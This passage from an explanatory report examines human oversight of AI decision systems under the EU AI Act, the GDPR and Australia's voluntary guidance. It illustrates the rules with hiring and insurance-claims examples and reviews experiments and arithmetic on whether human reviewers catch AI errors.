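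Article 14 then lists what the developer must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| The overseer must be able to | In the hiring system, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly | A warning that scores are less reliable for foreign qualifications, and an alert if average scores suddenly drop |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training with real examples of wrong scores that recruiters accepted |
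| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 71 means and which parts of the CV affected it |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all | A way to move an applicant up the list, or to fill a vacancy without the ranking |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that removes the scores and lists applications in order of arrival |

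Much of this list matches the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out for effective overseers. Overseers gain epistemic access by understanding the system and interpreting its output, and causal power by being able to override or stop it. But the list does not cover the overseer's intentions, which a bonus for filling vacancies quickly could undermine.

The list is also poorly suited to ranking systems. The recruiter can override the system's treatment of the 60 applicants whose CVs they read, but the most damaging mistakes are probably among the other 1,140. If the system has wrongly placed 3% of those applicants below the cut-off, the recruiter won't see about 34 people they should have seen. The recruiter could also read 40 randomly chosen CVs from below the cut-off. That would turn up only one or two mistakes per hiring round, but a pattern might emerge over ten rounds. Article 14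 doesn't mention sampling, though a developer could recommend it in the instructions.

Article 14 requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but not to reduce it. A banner reading "AI can make mistakes" might satisfy this requirement without changing what any recruiter does. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the Act's legislative history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least that it shouldn't fall on the developer alone. The bias depends partly on design, which the developer controls, but also on workload and other conditions at the deployer.

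Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's system identifies a visitor as a banned fan, two qualified employees must each confirm the match before anyone removes the visitor.

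The word "separately" is essential. Suppose each employee wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both will confirm only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if the second employee just copies the first. The real figure would probably fall in between, because a close lookalike can fool two careful people. The Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law treats the two-person rule as disproportionate. The exception may be reasonable in some cases, such as a border post with one officer on duty at night, but it can remove the second check where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

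### What the employer must do

Most of the logistics company's own duties are in Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*). The company must follow the developer's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For this company, that means a recruiter who understands the jobs, has learned how the system fails and can reject its ranking without asking a manager.

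Article 26 doesn't mention how much time human overseers should have. One could argue that a recruiter with ninety seconds per CV lacks "the necessary support", and a regulator might agree. But the article also lets the deployer organise its own resources for oversight, so the company could reply that staffing is its own decision. The article leaves recruiters' targets and bonuses to the company too.

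The company must then monitor the system in use. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the developer and the national regulator without undue delay and suspend use. Article 26 gives this power to suspend use to the company, but doesn't settle whether a recruiter who suspects discrimination can suspend the ranking or only report the suspicion.

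The company must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. This may be too short for a hiring system. An applicant rejected in January might not hear until September that others with foreign diplomas were also rejected, and by then the company could lawfully have deleted the logs. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which is an argument for keeping hiring logs longer, but data protection law discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need.

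An employer must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The logistics company must also tell applicants that it uses the system to help make decisions about them. The Act gives neither group a veto, but it lets EU countries adopt or keep laws that protect workers better.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the deployer must identify who is likely to be affected and how the system could harm them, describe the human oversight measures, and explain what it will do if the harm occurs. It then sends the results to the regulator. The duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to deployers that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The European Commission's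 *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services.

An ordinary logistics company therefore does not have to carry out such an assessment, while a city council using the same hiring system does. Rejected applicants suffer the same harm in both cases, so harm alone does not easily justify the difference. Data protection law will probably require the company to assess the risks to applicants' personal data, which narrows the gap. Even the council has to describe only how it oversees the system, and does not have to test whether that oversight works.

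### Monitoring, incidents and explanations

A single employer has too few applicants to detect most patterns of error, but the developer can combine evidence from hundreds of customers. Article 72 requires the developer to have a written plan for collecting and reviewing evidence from the system's use so that it can correct faults. The plan will work only if employers pass on useful information, such as how often recruiters overrule the ranking and for which applicants.

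The AI Act has a separate procedure for serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition, which includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination by a hiring system can therefore be a serious incident even if nobody is injured. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the developer, then the importer or distributor and the regulator. Under Article 73, the developer must report the incident to the regulator within 15 days of becoming aware of it, with shorter deadlines for deaths and some other incidents.

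This procedure works better when a machine injures someone than when a ranking treats a group unfairly, because an injury is obvious, while discrimination may become visible only after months of statistics. It isn't clear when a developer "becomes aware" of discrimination that emerges slowly from its data. Guidance could help, and the Commission consulted on a draft for serious incidents in September 2025, but it had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the rules after the July 2026 amendment.

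Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of an Annex III system. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An honest reply from the logistics company might be, "The system ranked you 412th out of 1,200, and our recruiter read the first 60 applications." The applicant would then also know that no person had considered their CV.

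### When a human decision is only nominal

This applicant may already have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations can take cues from the GDPR when planning human oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

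The Spanish data protection authority's warning against fabricated human involvement concerns the word "solely". The EU Court of Justice addressed a related problem in its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023, where one company calculates a score and another makes the formal decision.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost every case where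 the score was poor.

The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its score, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The same gap could easily arise in hiring, where the developer knows how the system scores CVs and the employer sends the rejection letters.

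The logistics company can hardly claim that a person decided on the 1,140 applicants whose CVs nobody opened. The recruiter chose to stop at 60, but that choice involved no judgement about any particular applicant. The GDPR's introduction gives e-recruiting without human intervention as an example of a solely automated decision. It is less clear whether a person decided on the top 60. A recruiter who reads each CV and sometimes prefers number 48 to number 5 is deciding, but one who always invites the first 20 might not be. *SCHUFA* doesn't specify how often a person must follow a score before they are drawing "strongly" on it. As with the bank's refusals, testing the recruiter with planted errors would reveal more than logging how often they agree with the ranking.

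A genuine human decision takes a case outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't change a system's high-risk status under the AI Act, which requires the developer and deployer to make genuine oversight possible. A company that only wants to avoid Article 22 has a reason to exaggerate its recruiter's role, while the AI Act at least requires the recruiter to have the training, authority and tools for that role.

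### What changed in July 2026

The amendments are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It changed the dates more than the duties:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | Duties apply from 2 August 2026 | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products and their safety components | Duties apply from 2 August 2027 | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
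| AI literacy | Organisations take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff have a sufficient level | Organisations take measures to support its development and need not guarantee any particular level |
| Developer's monitoring plan | The Commission sets a binding template | The Commission publishes guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Adds to any data protection assessment | Can refer to that assessment or copy relevant parts |
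| Articles 14, 26, 73 and 86 | – | Wording unchanged |

The EU did not postpone Articles 72, 73 and 86 of the Act, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they have almost nothing to apply to until December 2027, when the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect.

The AI literacy duty applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, and has been in force since February 2025. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' reasons for relaxing it, mainly that the stricter version didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. The change won't weaken the training that overseers of high-risk systems need, because Article 26 still requires it. But until Article 26 applies, the logistics company only has to support its recruiter's understanding of AI in some way, and nobody has to check whether the recruiter learned anything.

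The new dates also affect systems already in use. The Act won't apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the Act's start date for such systems unless its design later changes significantly. According to the legislators' explanation, the exemption extends to later copies of the same model. The logistics company could therefore buy a hiring system in 2029 and have none of the duties in Article 26, because the developer sold the first copy in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but private employers have no such deadline. Developers update most software often, which may limit the exemption, depending on which updates regulators consider significant.

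The main argument for the delay was that the supporting rules weren't ready. European standards bodies write harmonised technical standards at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In July 2026 the legislators cited the delayed availability of these standards as a reason for the new dates. The ISO/IEC draft on human oversight is an international document and doesn't by itself give developers this legal protection. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published its own guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. National enforcement was also behind. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only five countries had formally notified the Commission of their contact points, with three more awaiting final national decisions.

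In these circumstances, developers would have had to guess what "effectively" means, and one country might have punished a guess that another accepted. When it proposed the amendments in November 2025, the European Commission argued that such problems put key parts of the Act at risk. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted the delay to depend on when supporting measures were ready, but the final law has fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan around. In comments to the Council of the European Union, Finland had asked for companies and public bodies to get sufficient notice well before August 2026, and opposed additions that could slow the negotiations. But the amendment took effect six days before the original deadline.

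The argument against delay is that employers are already ranking applicants, and a better standard in 2028 will not help a person wrongly rejected in 2027. Delay also rewards organisations that did little to prepare, and it enlarges the group of older systems that may never have to comply. Some of the duties do not depend on technical standards. The logistics company could train its recruiter, keep its logs and tell applicants about the system without one. The case for delay is therefore weaker for deployers than for developers. Some of it still holds for deployers, because Article 26 requires them to follow the developer's instructions, and until Article 14 applies, the Act does not require the developer to specify oversight measures in those instructions.

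### Can people do what the law requires?

A more basic objection is that people may not be able to provide the oversight the law requires. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies call for. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on human reviewers. Green also argued that such policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong.

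Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify its use and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal, which would need democratic approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests this approach for the AI Act. The approach would suit the city council better than the logistics company, which has no voters. A works council could perhaps play a similar role, but the AI Act gives workers' representatives only a right to information.

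Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 makes the developer responsible for a design that people can oversee, and that design can change behaviour without relying on anyone's vigilance. For instance, the developer of a hiring tool could hide a candidate's score until the recruiter has written a short assessment of the CV. Article 26 adds that the people overseeing the system must have training and authority. A policy that only told officials to use their own judgement would include none of these requirements.

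Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to test an oversight design on actual overseers. For hiring systems, the developer also carries out the pre-market assessment itself, without an outside body, so it could list a warning, an explanation screen and a stop button and conclude that oversight is effective. A design that works in the developer's office may still fail at a company where one recruiter handles 1,200 applications in a week. For this reason, Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that duties focused on developers can deal with automation bias.

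They propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. A standard could go further and require a trial. The developer of the hiring system might give 50 recruiters a normal day's workload that includes strong applicants with wrongly low scores, and report how many of those scores the recruiters correct with and without each oversight feature. This would provide much of the evidence Green demands without changing the Act, because the word "effectively" is already in Article 14. If the standards only list features that a system must have, his objection will still apply in December 2027.

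## Australia's guidance for ordinary organisations

Most organisations that use AI buy it from someone else, and few have staff to govern it, as Microsoft does in its Office of Responsible AI. Australia has no general AI law that gives them duties like those the EU's AI Act places on deployers. Instead, the National AI Centre, part of the government's industry department, offers six voluntary practices for any organisation in its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025).

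Suppose a home insurer with 300 staff has bought a system that reads claims, checks the receipts and repair quotes, and decides whether to pay and how much. The system handles 1,200 claims a day. The insurer has a head of claims, an IT manager and a part-time lawyer, but nobody whose main job is AI.

### From ten guardrails to six practices

The guidance, published in October 2025, replaced the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024, a set of ten "guardrails". These were also voluntary, but their drafters expected a law to follow. *The 10 guardrails*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says an organisation's records might one day contribute to mandatory assessments of high-risk uses.

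The new version merges the guardrails and adds advice for developers. For instance, the old guardrails on complaints and on consulting affected people now fall mostly under one practice on impacts. The law firm Allens explains in *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025) that an organisation can start with the basics and add to them as its use of AI grows.

The shorter 2025 text is easier to use but omits some helpful detail. Under both versions, organisations should set acceptance criteria, the results a system must achieve before deployment. In 2024 each criterion had to be measurable, address a particular harm and come with a written justification. In the 2025 text the criteria need only be "clear" and reflect the system's use and risks, which gives less help to a head of claims who has never written one.

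The guidance comes in a short "foundations" version and a fuller "implementation" version. In October 2025 the National AI Centre aimed the foundations version at small businesses and charities, and the implementation version at governance professionals and technical experts. On its website, the Centre now sorts readers by what they do with AI and directs anyone with a higher-risk use to the implementation version. This is an improvement, because a small insurer can do as much damage to a customer as a large one. The Centre has also been preparing advice on risk assessment and AI agents, and its *AI best practice and guidance program* scheduled consultations on both for July to September 2026.

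### The six practices at a small insurer

| Practice | Where a beginner starts | What the full version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Put a senior leader in charge of AI and write a policy | A named person for each system, with authority and resources |
| Understand impacts | Work out whom the system could harm and open a complaints channel | Continued contact with affected people |
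| Manage risks | Screen for uses that are unacceptable or need extra care | Written risk limits, and a fresh assessment after adding safeguards |
| Share information | Keep an AI register and tell people when AI is involved | Test results, data sources and review dates in the register |
| Test and monitor | Ask the supplier for proof of testing, then run tests too | Documented approval before launch, and audits where the risk justifies them |
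| Maintain human control | Match oversight to the stakes and build in ways to override or stop | A plan for retiring the system |

The head of claims is the obvious person to be accountable for the claims system. Under the full version, this person must authorise its launch in writing, with reasons based on the test results. But the head of claims may also have a target for cutting processing costs, and the guidance doesn't address that conflict. A small insurer could ask whoever handles complaints to countersign.

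The register is probably the most useful document for an organisation like this, because the organisation may not know how much AI it has. The National AI Centre wants the register to include AI inside other products, such as human resources software. A good entry for the claims system would give the system's purpose, known weaknesses and next review date. If the supplier never tested the system on flood claims, the entry should record that.

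In its impact assessment, the insurer has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and pay particular attention to vulnerable people. For example, the system might work badly for customers who send handwritten receipts. The insurer must also consider what happens if it doesn't use the system. This is sensible because a customer with a damaged roof may prefer a slightly less reliable answer today to a careful one in three weeks.

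The supplier has much of the information the insurer needs. The two should agree on who monitors performance, who intervenes and who deals with faults. The insurer should also request the supplier's test methods and results and compare them with its own criteria, because a 98% accuracy figure means little if it comes from car claims in another country.

The guidance can't give a small customer bargaining power, though. Even large customers struggle with this. In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed a group of large institutions and saw little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, changes to the model or notice of incidents (APRA, 2026). It also found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations. If the supplier won't share its results, the insurer can still run 300 closed claims through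 the system and compare its answers with the decisions of experienced staff.

Customers need a way to challenge a decision, and the employees who review complaints must be able to start redress when the insurer owes it. Someone should also look for patterns, since six complaints about water damage in one month may have a single cause. The insurer should report serious incidents to the relevant regulator, and the Centre recommends reporting near misses too.

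The practice on human control requires training on how each system fails and when to step in. It doesn't mention automation bias, although the 2024 guardrails warned that over-reliance might change as users got used to a system.

The guidance covers retiring an AI system more fully than most standards do. The insurer should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the system and who would do it, and identify which other systems depend on it. It must work out how to recover its data and whom to tell. It also needs another way to settle claims in the meantime, which in practice means keeping enough staff who can still settle them by hand. APRA found weak controls over decommissioning even at the large firms.

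### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Nobody checks whether an organisation follows the guidance. An organisation that wants outside confirmation can seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, like those Microsoft has for several products. The Centre aligned its six practices with this 2023 standard, which covers the policies, responsibilities and routines for governing an organisation's AI.

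Independent certification companies, not ISO, issue the certificates, normally after a two-stage audit. The auditor first reads the documents, including the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, and a statement of which of the standard's 38 reference controls the organisation uses and why it leaves out the others. Then the auditor checks whether people do what the documents describe. At the insurer, an auditor might pick the claims system from the register, ask who approved it, read the test report, interview a reviewer and trace two complaints from arrival to reply. The auditor also examines the insurer's internal audits and what managers did about the faults those audits revealed. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

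None of this requires the auditor to run claims through the system and count the mistakes. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so each organisation chooses its own. The insurer might accept wrong decisions on up to 5% of claims, measure 4.8% and discuss the figure every quarter, while a competitor sets a limit of 1% and measures 0.8%. Both can be certified, even though the insurer's error rate is six times as high.

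A buyer should also read the scope printed on a supplier's certificate. The certificate may cover only how one office develops software, and it can't cover how the insurer's own staff use the product. APRA also criticised firms for relying on checks at a single point in time, which suit AI models badly because their performance can change. A yearly audit has the same problem, but an auditor would at least notice if nobody had opened the register for months, which might well go unnoticed at an uncertified company.

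### Four reviewers and 1,200 claims

The short version of the guidance suggests "mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions", and the full version tells organisations to provide enough human effort. Neither version specifies how much. At the insurer, spending four minutes on each of the 1,200 daily claims would take 80 hours of work a day. If each reviewer can check claims carefully for six hours a day, the insurer needs 14 reviewers. It has four, who can spend an average of 72 seconds on each claim.

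A reviewer who has 300 claims to check in a day has too little time to catch many ordinary mistakes. For example, if a burst pipe ruins a customer's kitchen floor, the repair quote might be for $2,800. The scan is crooked, so the system reads $800 and approves that amount. The reviewer's screen shows an approved claim for $800 and a summary that matches it. The reviewer would find the error only by reading the quote itself, and would have to do the same for every other claim that day.

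The same four people could instead spend ten minutes on each of 144 claims. The insurer could flag 120 of these, for example the day's 90 refusals plus 30 claims that involve large sums or that the system marks as uncertain. It would pick the other 24 at random from the 1,080 unflagged claims.

| Design | Reviewers | Time per claim | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every claim properly | 14 | 4 minutes | Errors that take a phone call or a longer investigation to find |
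| Check every claim with current staff | 4 | 72 seconds | Most errors that don't show on the summary screen |
| Check 120 flagged claims | 4 | 12 minutes | Every error in a claim without a flag |
| Check 120 flagged and 24 random claims | 4 | 10 minutes | Most individual errors in claims without a flag, but not how common they are |

The last design gives every customer facing a refusal a ten-minute review, which is long enough for a person to read the documents. This seems better than spending 72 seconds on every claim, even though it leaves 1,056 claims a day that no person looks at.

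Checking random claims leaves reviewers two minutes less for each flagged claim and directly helps very few customers. If the system underpays 2% of unflagged claims, or about 22 a day, the reviewers will find one roughly every other day. But the checks let the insurer estimate how often the system underpays. After 20 working days, the reviewers will have checked 480 random claims and found about ten underpayments. The true rate is then probably between 1% and 4%, so the system has underpaid between 200 and 800 customers that month. The insurer can look at what the ten cases have in common, find the crooked scans and search for the other underpaid claims.

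If the insurer had reviewed only flagged claims, it wouldn't have learned any of this. The system was confident, and many customers wouldn't have complained because the sums were small and they had received some money. Reviewers would have corrected real errors among the flagged claims every day, so the insurer would have had good reason to think its oversight was working.

Even if the system underpays 2% of claims, the reviewers will find no underpayments in the sample on about six days in ten, so a day without errors proves very little. A month's sample will include only about five claims of a type that makes up 1% of the total, so the insurer may need to draw extra claims of that type. To limit automation bias, the reviewers should settle each random claim before they see the system's answer. The insurer also needs the planted errors that the EDPS recommends, because the random sample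 measures the system's accuracy but not whether the reviewers catch its mistakes.

APRA's letter also criticises firms for relying on sample-based checks, and few of those APRA reviewed had continuous monitoring. Sampling daily avoids most of this problem. If an update tripled the underpayment rate to 6%, the reviewers would find about 14 cases in the next ten working days instead of five.

### How many organisations do this

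The best national figures come from the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), a government-sponsored survey by the research company Fifth Quadrant. In April and May 2025, 418 people with influence over AI decisions answered an online questionnaire about 45 practices. All worked at organisations that had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI.

The average score was 43 out of 100, which overstates how much organisations had in place. A practice earns two points if it is in place and one if it is only planned. An organisation that planned all 45 practices but had none in place would therefore score 50, enough for "Implementing", the second-highest of four bands. Fifth Quadrant's figures for each band imply that the average organisation had 14 or 15 practices in place, about a third.

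Human oversight is even less common. Only 23% of organisations had fully implemented it, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025). In the lowest band, around 80% of organisations said they had implemented AI standards or guidelines, but they had only four or five of the practices on average, and just 17% had a way for people to intervene in critical AI decisions. An organisation that reports having a standard may therefore have little in place beyond the document itself.

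The respondents had a stake in how well their organisation manages AI, and nobody checked their answers, so the real figures could well be lower. The survey also left out businesses with fewer than 20 staff, although many small firms use AI. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* cites a separate government-commissioned survey in which 43% of small and medium businesses had adopted some AI by the summer of 2025–26.

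APRA's review covered only large financial firms and gives no percentages, but it is better evidence in that a regulator asked the questions. All the firms were adopting AI, and many in the industry were trying or introducing it for work such as sorting claims. Most recognised that existing rules applied to AI risk, but few had put governance into practice, and monitoring after launch was weak.

### Does voluntary guidance change anything?

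In September 2024 the government had also proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. It later abandoned them with almost no explanation, as Henry Fraser, a legal researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* (2026). Two and a half years of consultation had found existing laws inadequate, yet the new plan relied on them. Fraser points out that the government never acknowledged this contradiction.

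The survey gives critics some support, because it shows no sign that the voluntary standard had a large effect. About eight months after the standard came out, the average score was one point lower than the year before. That decline isn't meaningful, since many respondents were new to AI and the share of organisations in the top band rose from 8% to 12%. The survey was done too early to measure any effect of the October 2025 guidance.

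*Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, makes the government's case for flexibility. Australia's consumer, privacy and other laws mostly apply whatever technology a company uses, so an insurer that discriminates can't excuse itself by blaming software. Existing regulators also know their own industries. Guidance is quick to revise. The Centre replaced its standard after 13 months, while the EU needed an amending law to postpone its duties. A florist with a chatbot also doesn't need the same paperwork as an insurer.

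The weakness in this argument is that general laws mostly help people who know something has gone wrong. A customer who got $800 instead of $2,800 may never find out, and the company won't either unless it checks.

Insurers already have binding duties to manage risk, and those duties cover AI, but APRA found that few of the firms had put them into practice. So legal force alone isn't enough. Still, the gaps came to light because a regulator looked for them, and a company that uses AI to rank rental applicants has no prudential regulator to check how it monitors the system. APRA says it will pursue enforcement where appropriate. Insurance News' *APRA tells insurers to improve oversight of AI dangers* reports that the regulator plans no extra requirements.

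New legislation is coming, but most of it will not apply to ordinary organisations. On 10 November 2026 the prime minister announced a regulator with powers to impose significant penalties. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the regulator's rules will apply to frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. These companies will have to accept independent evaluation and report incidents quickly.

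One duty does apply to ordinary organisations covered by the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, their privacy policies must disclose when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports, based on the privacy regulator's guidance, that having a person review the output doesn't remove this duty. The insurer's customers will be able to find out that a program helps decide their claims, but not how often it is wrong. The government could close much of that gap by requiring organisations to check a random sample of these decisions and show a regulator the error rate on request. Organisations could still choose how to run the rest of their oversight.

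## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI mistakes

Researchers can test Ben Green's objection that people can't provide the oversight laws require, because it is a claim about behaviour. They choose cases with known answers, show some participants an AI system's advice, and count everyone's mistakes. Over a hundred experiments now compare people, AI systems and the two together. In some newer ones, researchers plant errors in the advice to see who notices.

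### Lay people and a risk score

In many American courts, judges see a statistical risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how such a score affects the person who reads it. They built a scoring model from the records of 47,141 defendants and recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit a crime or miss a court date if released. About half also saw the model's score. Courts had released all these defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened after their release.

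The score improved participants' estimates, but participants who had it still did worse than the score alone. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, participants averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, compared with 0.807 for the score alone. Without the score, they wrongly rated 17.7% of harmless defendants as likely to cause trouble. That share fell to 14.8% with the score and was 10.1% for the score alone.

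Participants also couldn't tell when to trust the score. Those who were more confident were less accurate, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy had no clear relation to how accurate it had been in the cases they saw.

The results differed by race. When the score was higher than the average estimate of people who hadn't seen it, seeing it moved participants' estimates an average of 68% of the way to the score for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. For example, if people without the score estimated the risk at 30% on average and people shown a score of 50% estimated it at 42%, the score moved estimates 60% of the way. Participants also estimated a higher risk than the score more often for Black defendants (30% of the time) than for white defendants (22%).

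Green and Chen attribute part of this to double counting. The score already accounted for previous convictions, but participants who saw a long record raised their risk estimates further, and the Black defendants had longer records on average. A loan officer could make the same mistake by marking down a self-employed applicant for an irregular income that the system had already penalised.

These participants were lay people who earned about $3.54 each, and judges may behave differently. Green and Chen cite an analysis of Kentucky, which required risk scores in all pretrial decisions from 2011. The scores recommended release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Kentucky's judges seem to have mostly ignored the advice, whereas the online participants gave it more weight than their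 own judgement.

### Professionals and a discriminatory adviser

For a larger test, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023 (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so they had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained AI systems to predict the results. The "generic" systems used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" systems left out gender and nationality. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from a fair system, a generic one or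 none, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers told everyone who used a generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't help much. The professionals followed the generic systems as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. They lost that preference when they used a fair system, and they discriminated against women when they used a generic one, which strongly favoured men. The generic systems also made them less likely to choose Italians.

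Yet the professionals didn't follow either kind of system closely. Even when a system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. Both results can hold at once, which is a problem for anyone who monitors oversight by counting overrides. These professionals overrode the AI constantly, so their log would have looked like proof of independent judgement, but a small influence in the same direction across thousands of decisions was enough to change which group lost out.

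Most of the professionals would have earned more by following either kind of system every time. This advantage may be overstated, because the researchers trained and checked the systems on the same group of applicants.

In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They had what Sterz and colleagues call the causal power to correct the discrimination, but not quite the fitting intentions. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions as well as compliance with rules.

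*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) later found much stronger deference in an experiment on how biased AI advice affects hiring choices. The 528 participants saw five candidates for a job: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one candidate who lacked the qualifications (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often without AI or with neutral advice, but followed a severely biased system about 90% of the time (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). Even people who thought the advice was poor could be swayed by it.

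The choice of candidates may explain some of the gap between 55% and 90%. If four applicants are about equally good, a reviewer has no particular reason to reject any one recommendation. A reviewer with one shortlist can't see the bias, because it appears only in the pattern across many shortlists.

### How a review can add errors

Whether a review removes more errors than it adds depends on two rates. The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

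Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors fixes 12 and leaves 8. If the same reviewer also wrongly overrides 5% of the 980 correct decisions, they add 49 new errors. The total is then 57, nearly three times the original 20.

The review breaks even when the number of errors it adds equals the number it removes. Here it removes 12, so the reviewer can afford to spoil at most 12 of the 980 correct decisions, which is about 1.2%. In general, if *e* is the system's error rate and *d* is the detection rate, the break-even false override rate is *d* × *e* / (1 − *e*). It rises quickly as the system gets worse:

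| Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors caught at a 60% detection rate | Correct decisions | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 980 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 60 | 900 | 6.7% |
| 300 | 180 | 700 | 25.7% |

A reviewer who improves the results of a poor system can therefore worsen those of a good one while behaving in the same way. An organisation that installs a much better model but keeps the same review process should measure both rates again.

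Only 12 of this reviewer's 61 overrides were right. A second person could check just those 61 before they take effect, which is less work than repeating the whole review. If the second person judges nine in ten of them correctly, about 14 errors remain, fewer than the original 20.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they often aren't. If missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up scan, catching 12 tumours prevents as much harm as 120 needless scans cause, so a reviewer who catches 12 and causes 49 needless scans does more good than harm. The break-even false override rate is then about 12%. A bank or hospital has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other before it can say whether its reviewers help.

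### How many errors reviewers catch

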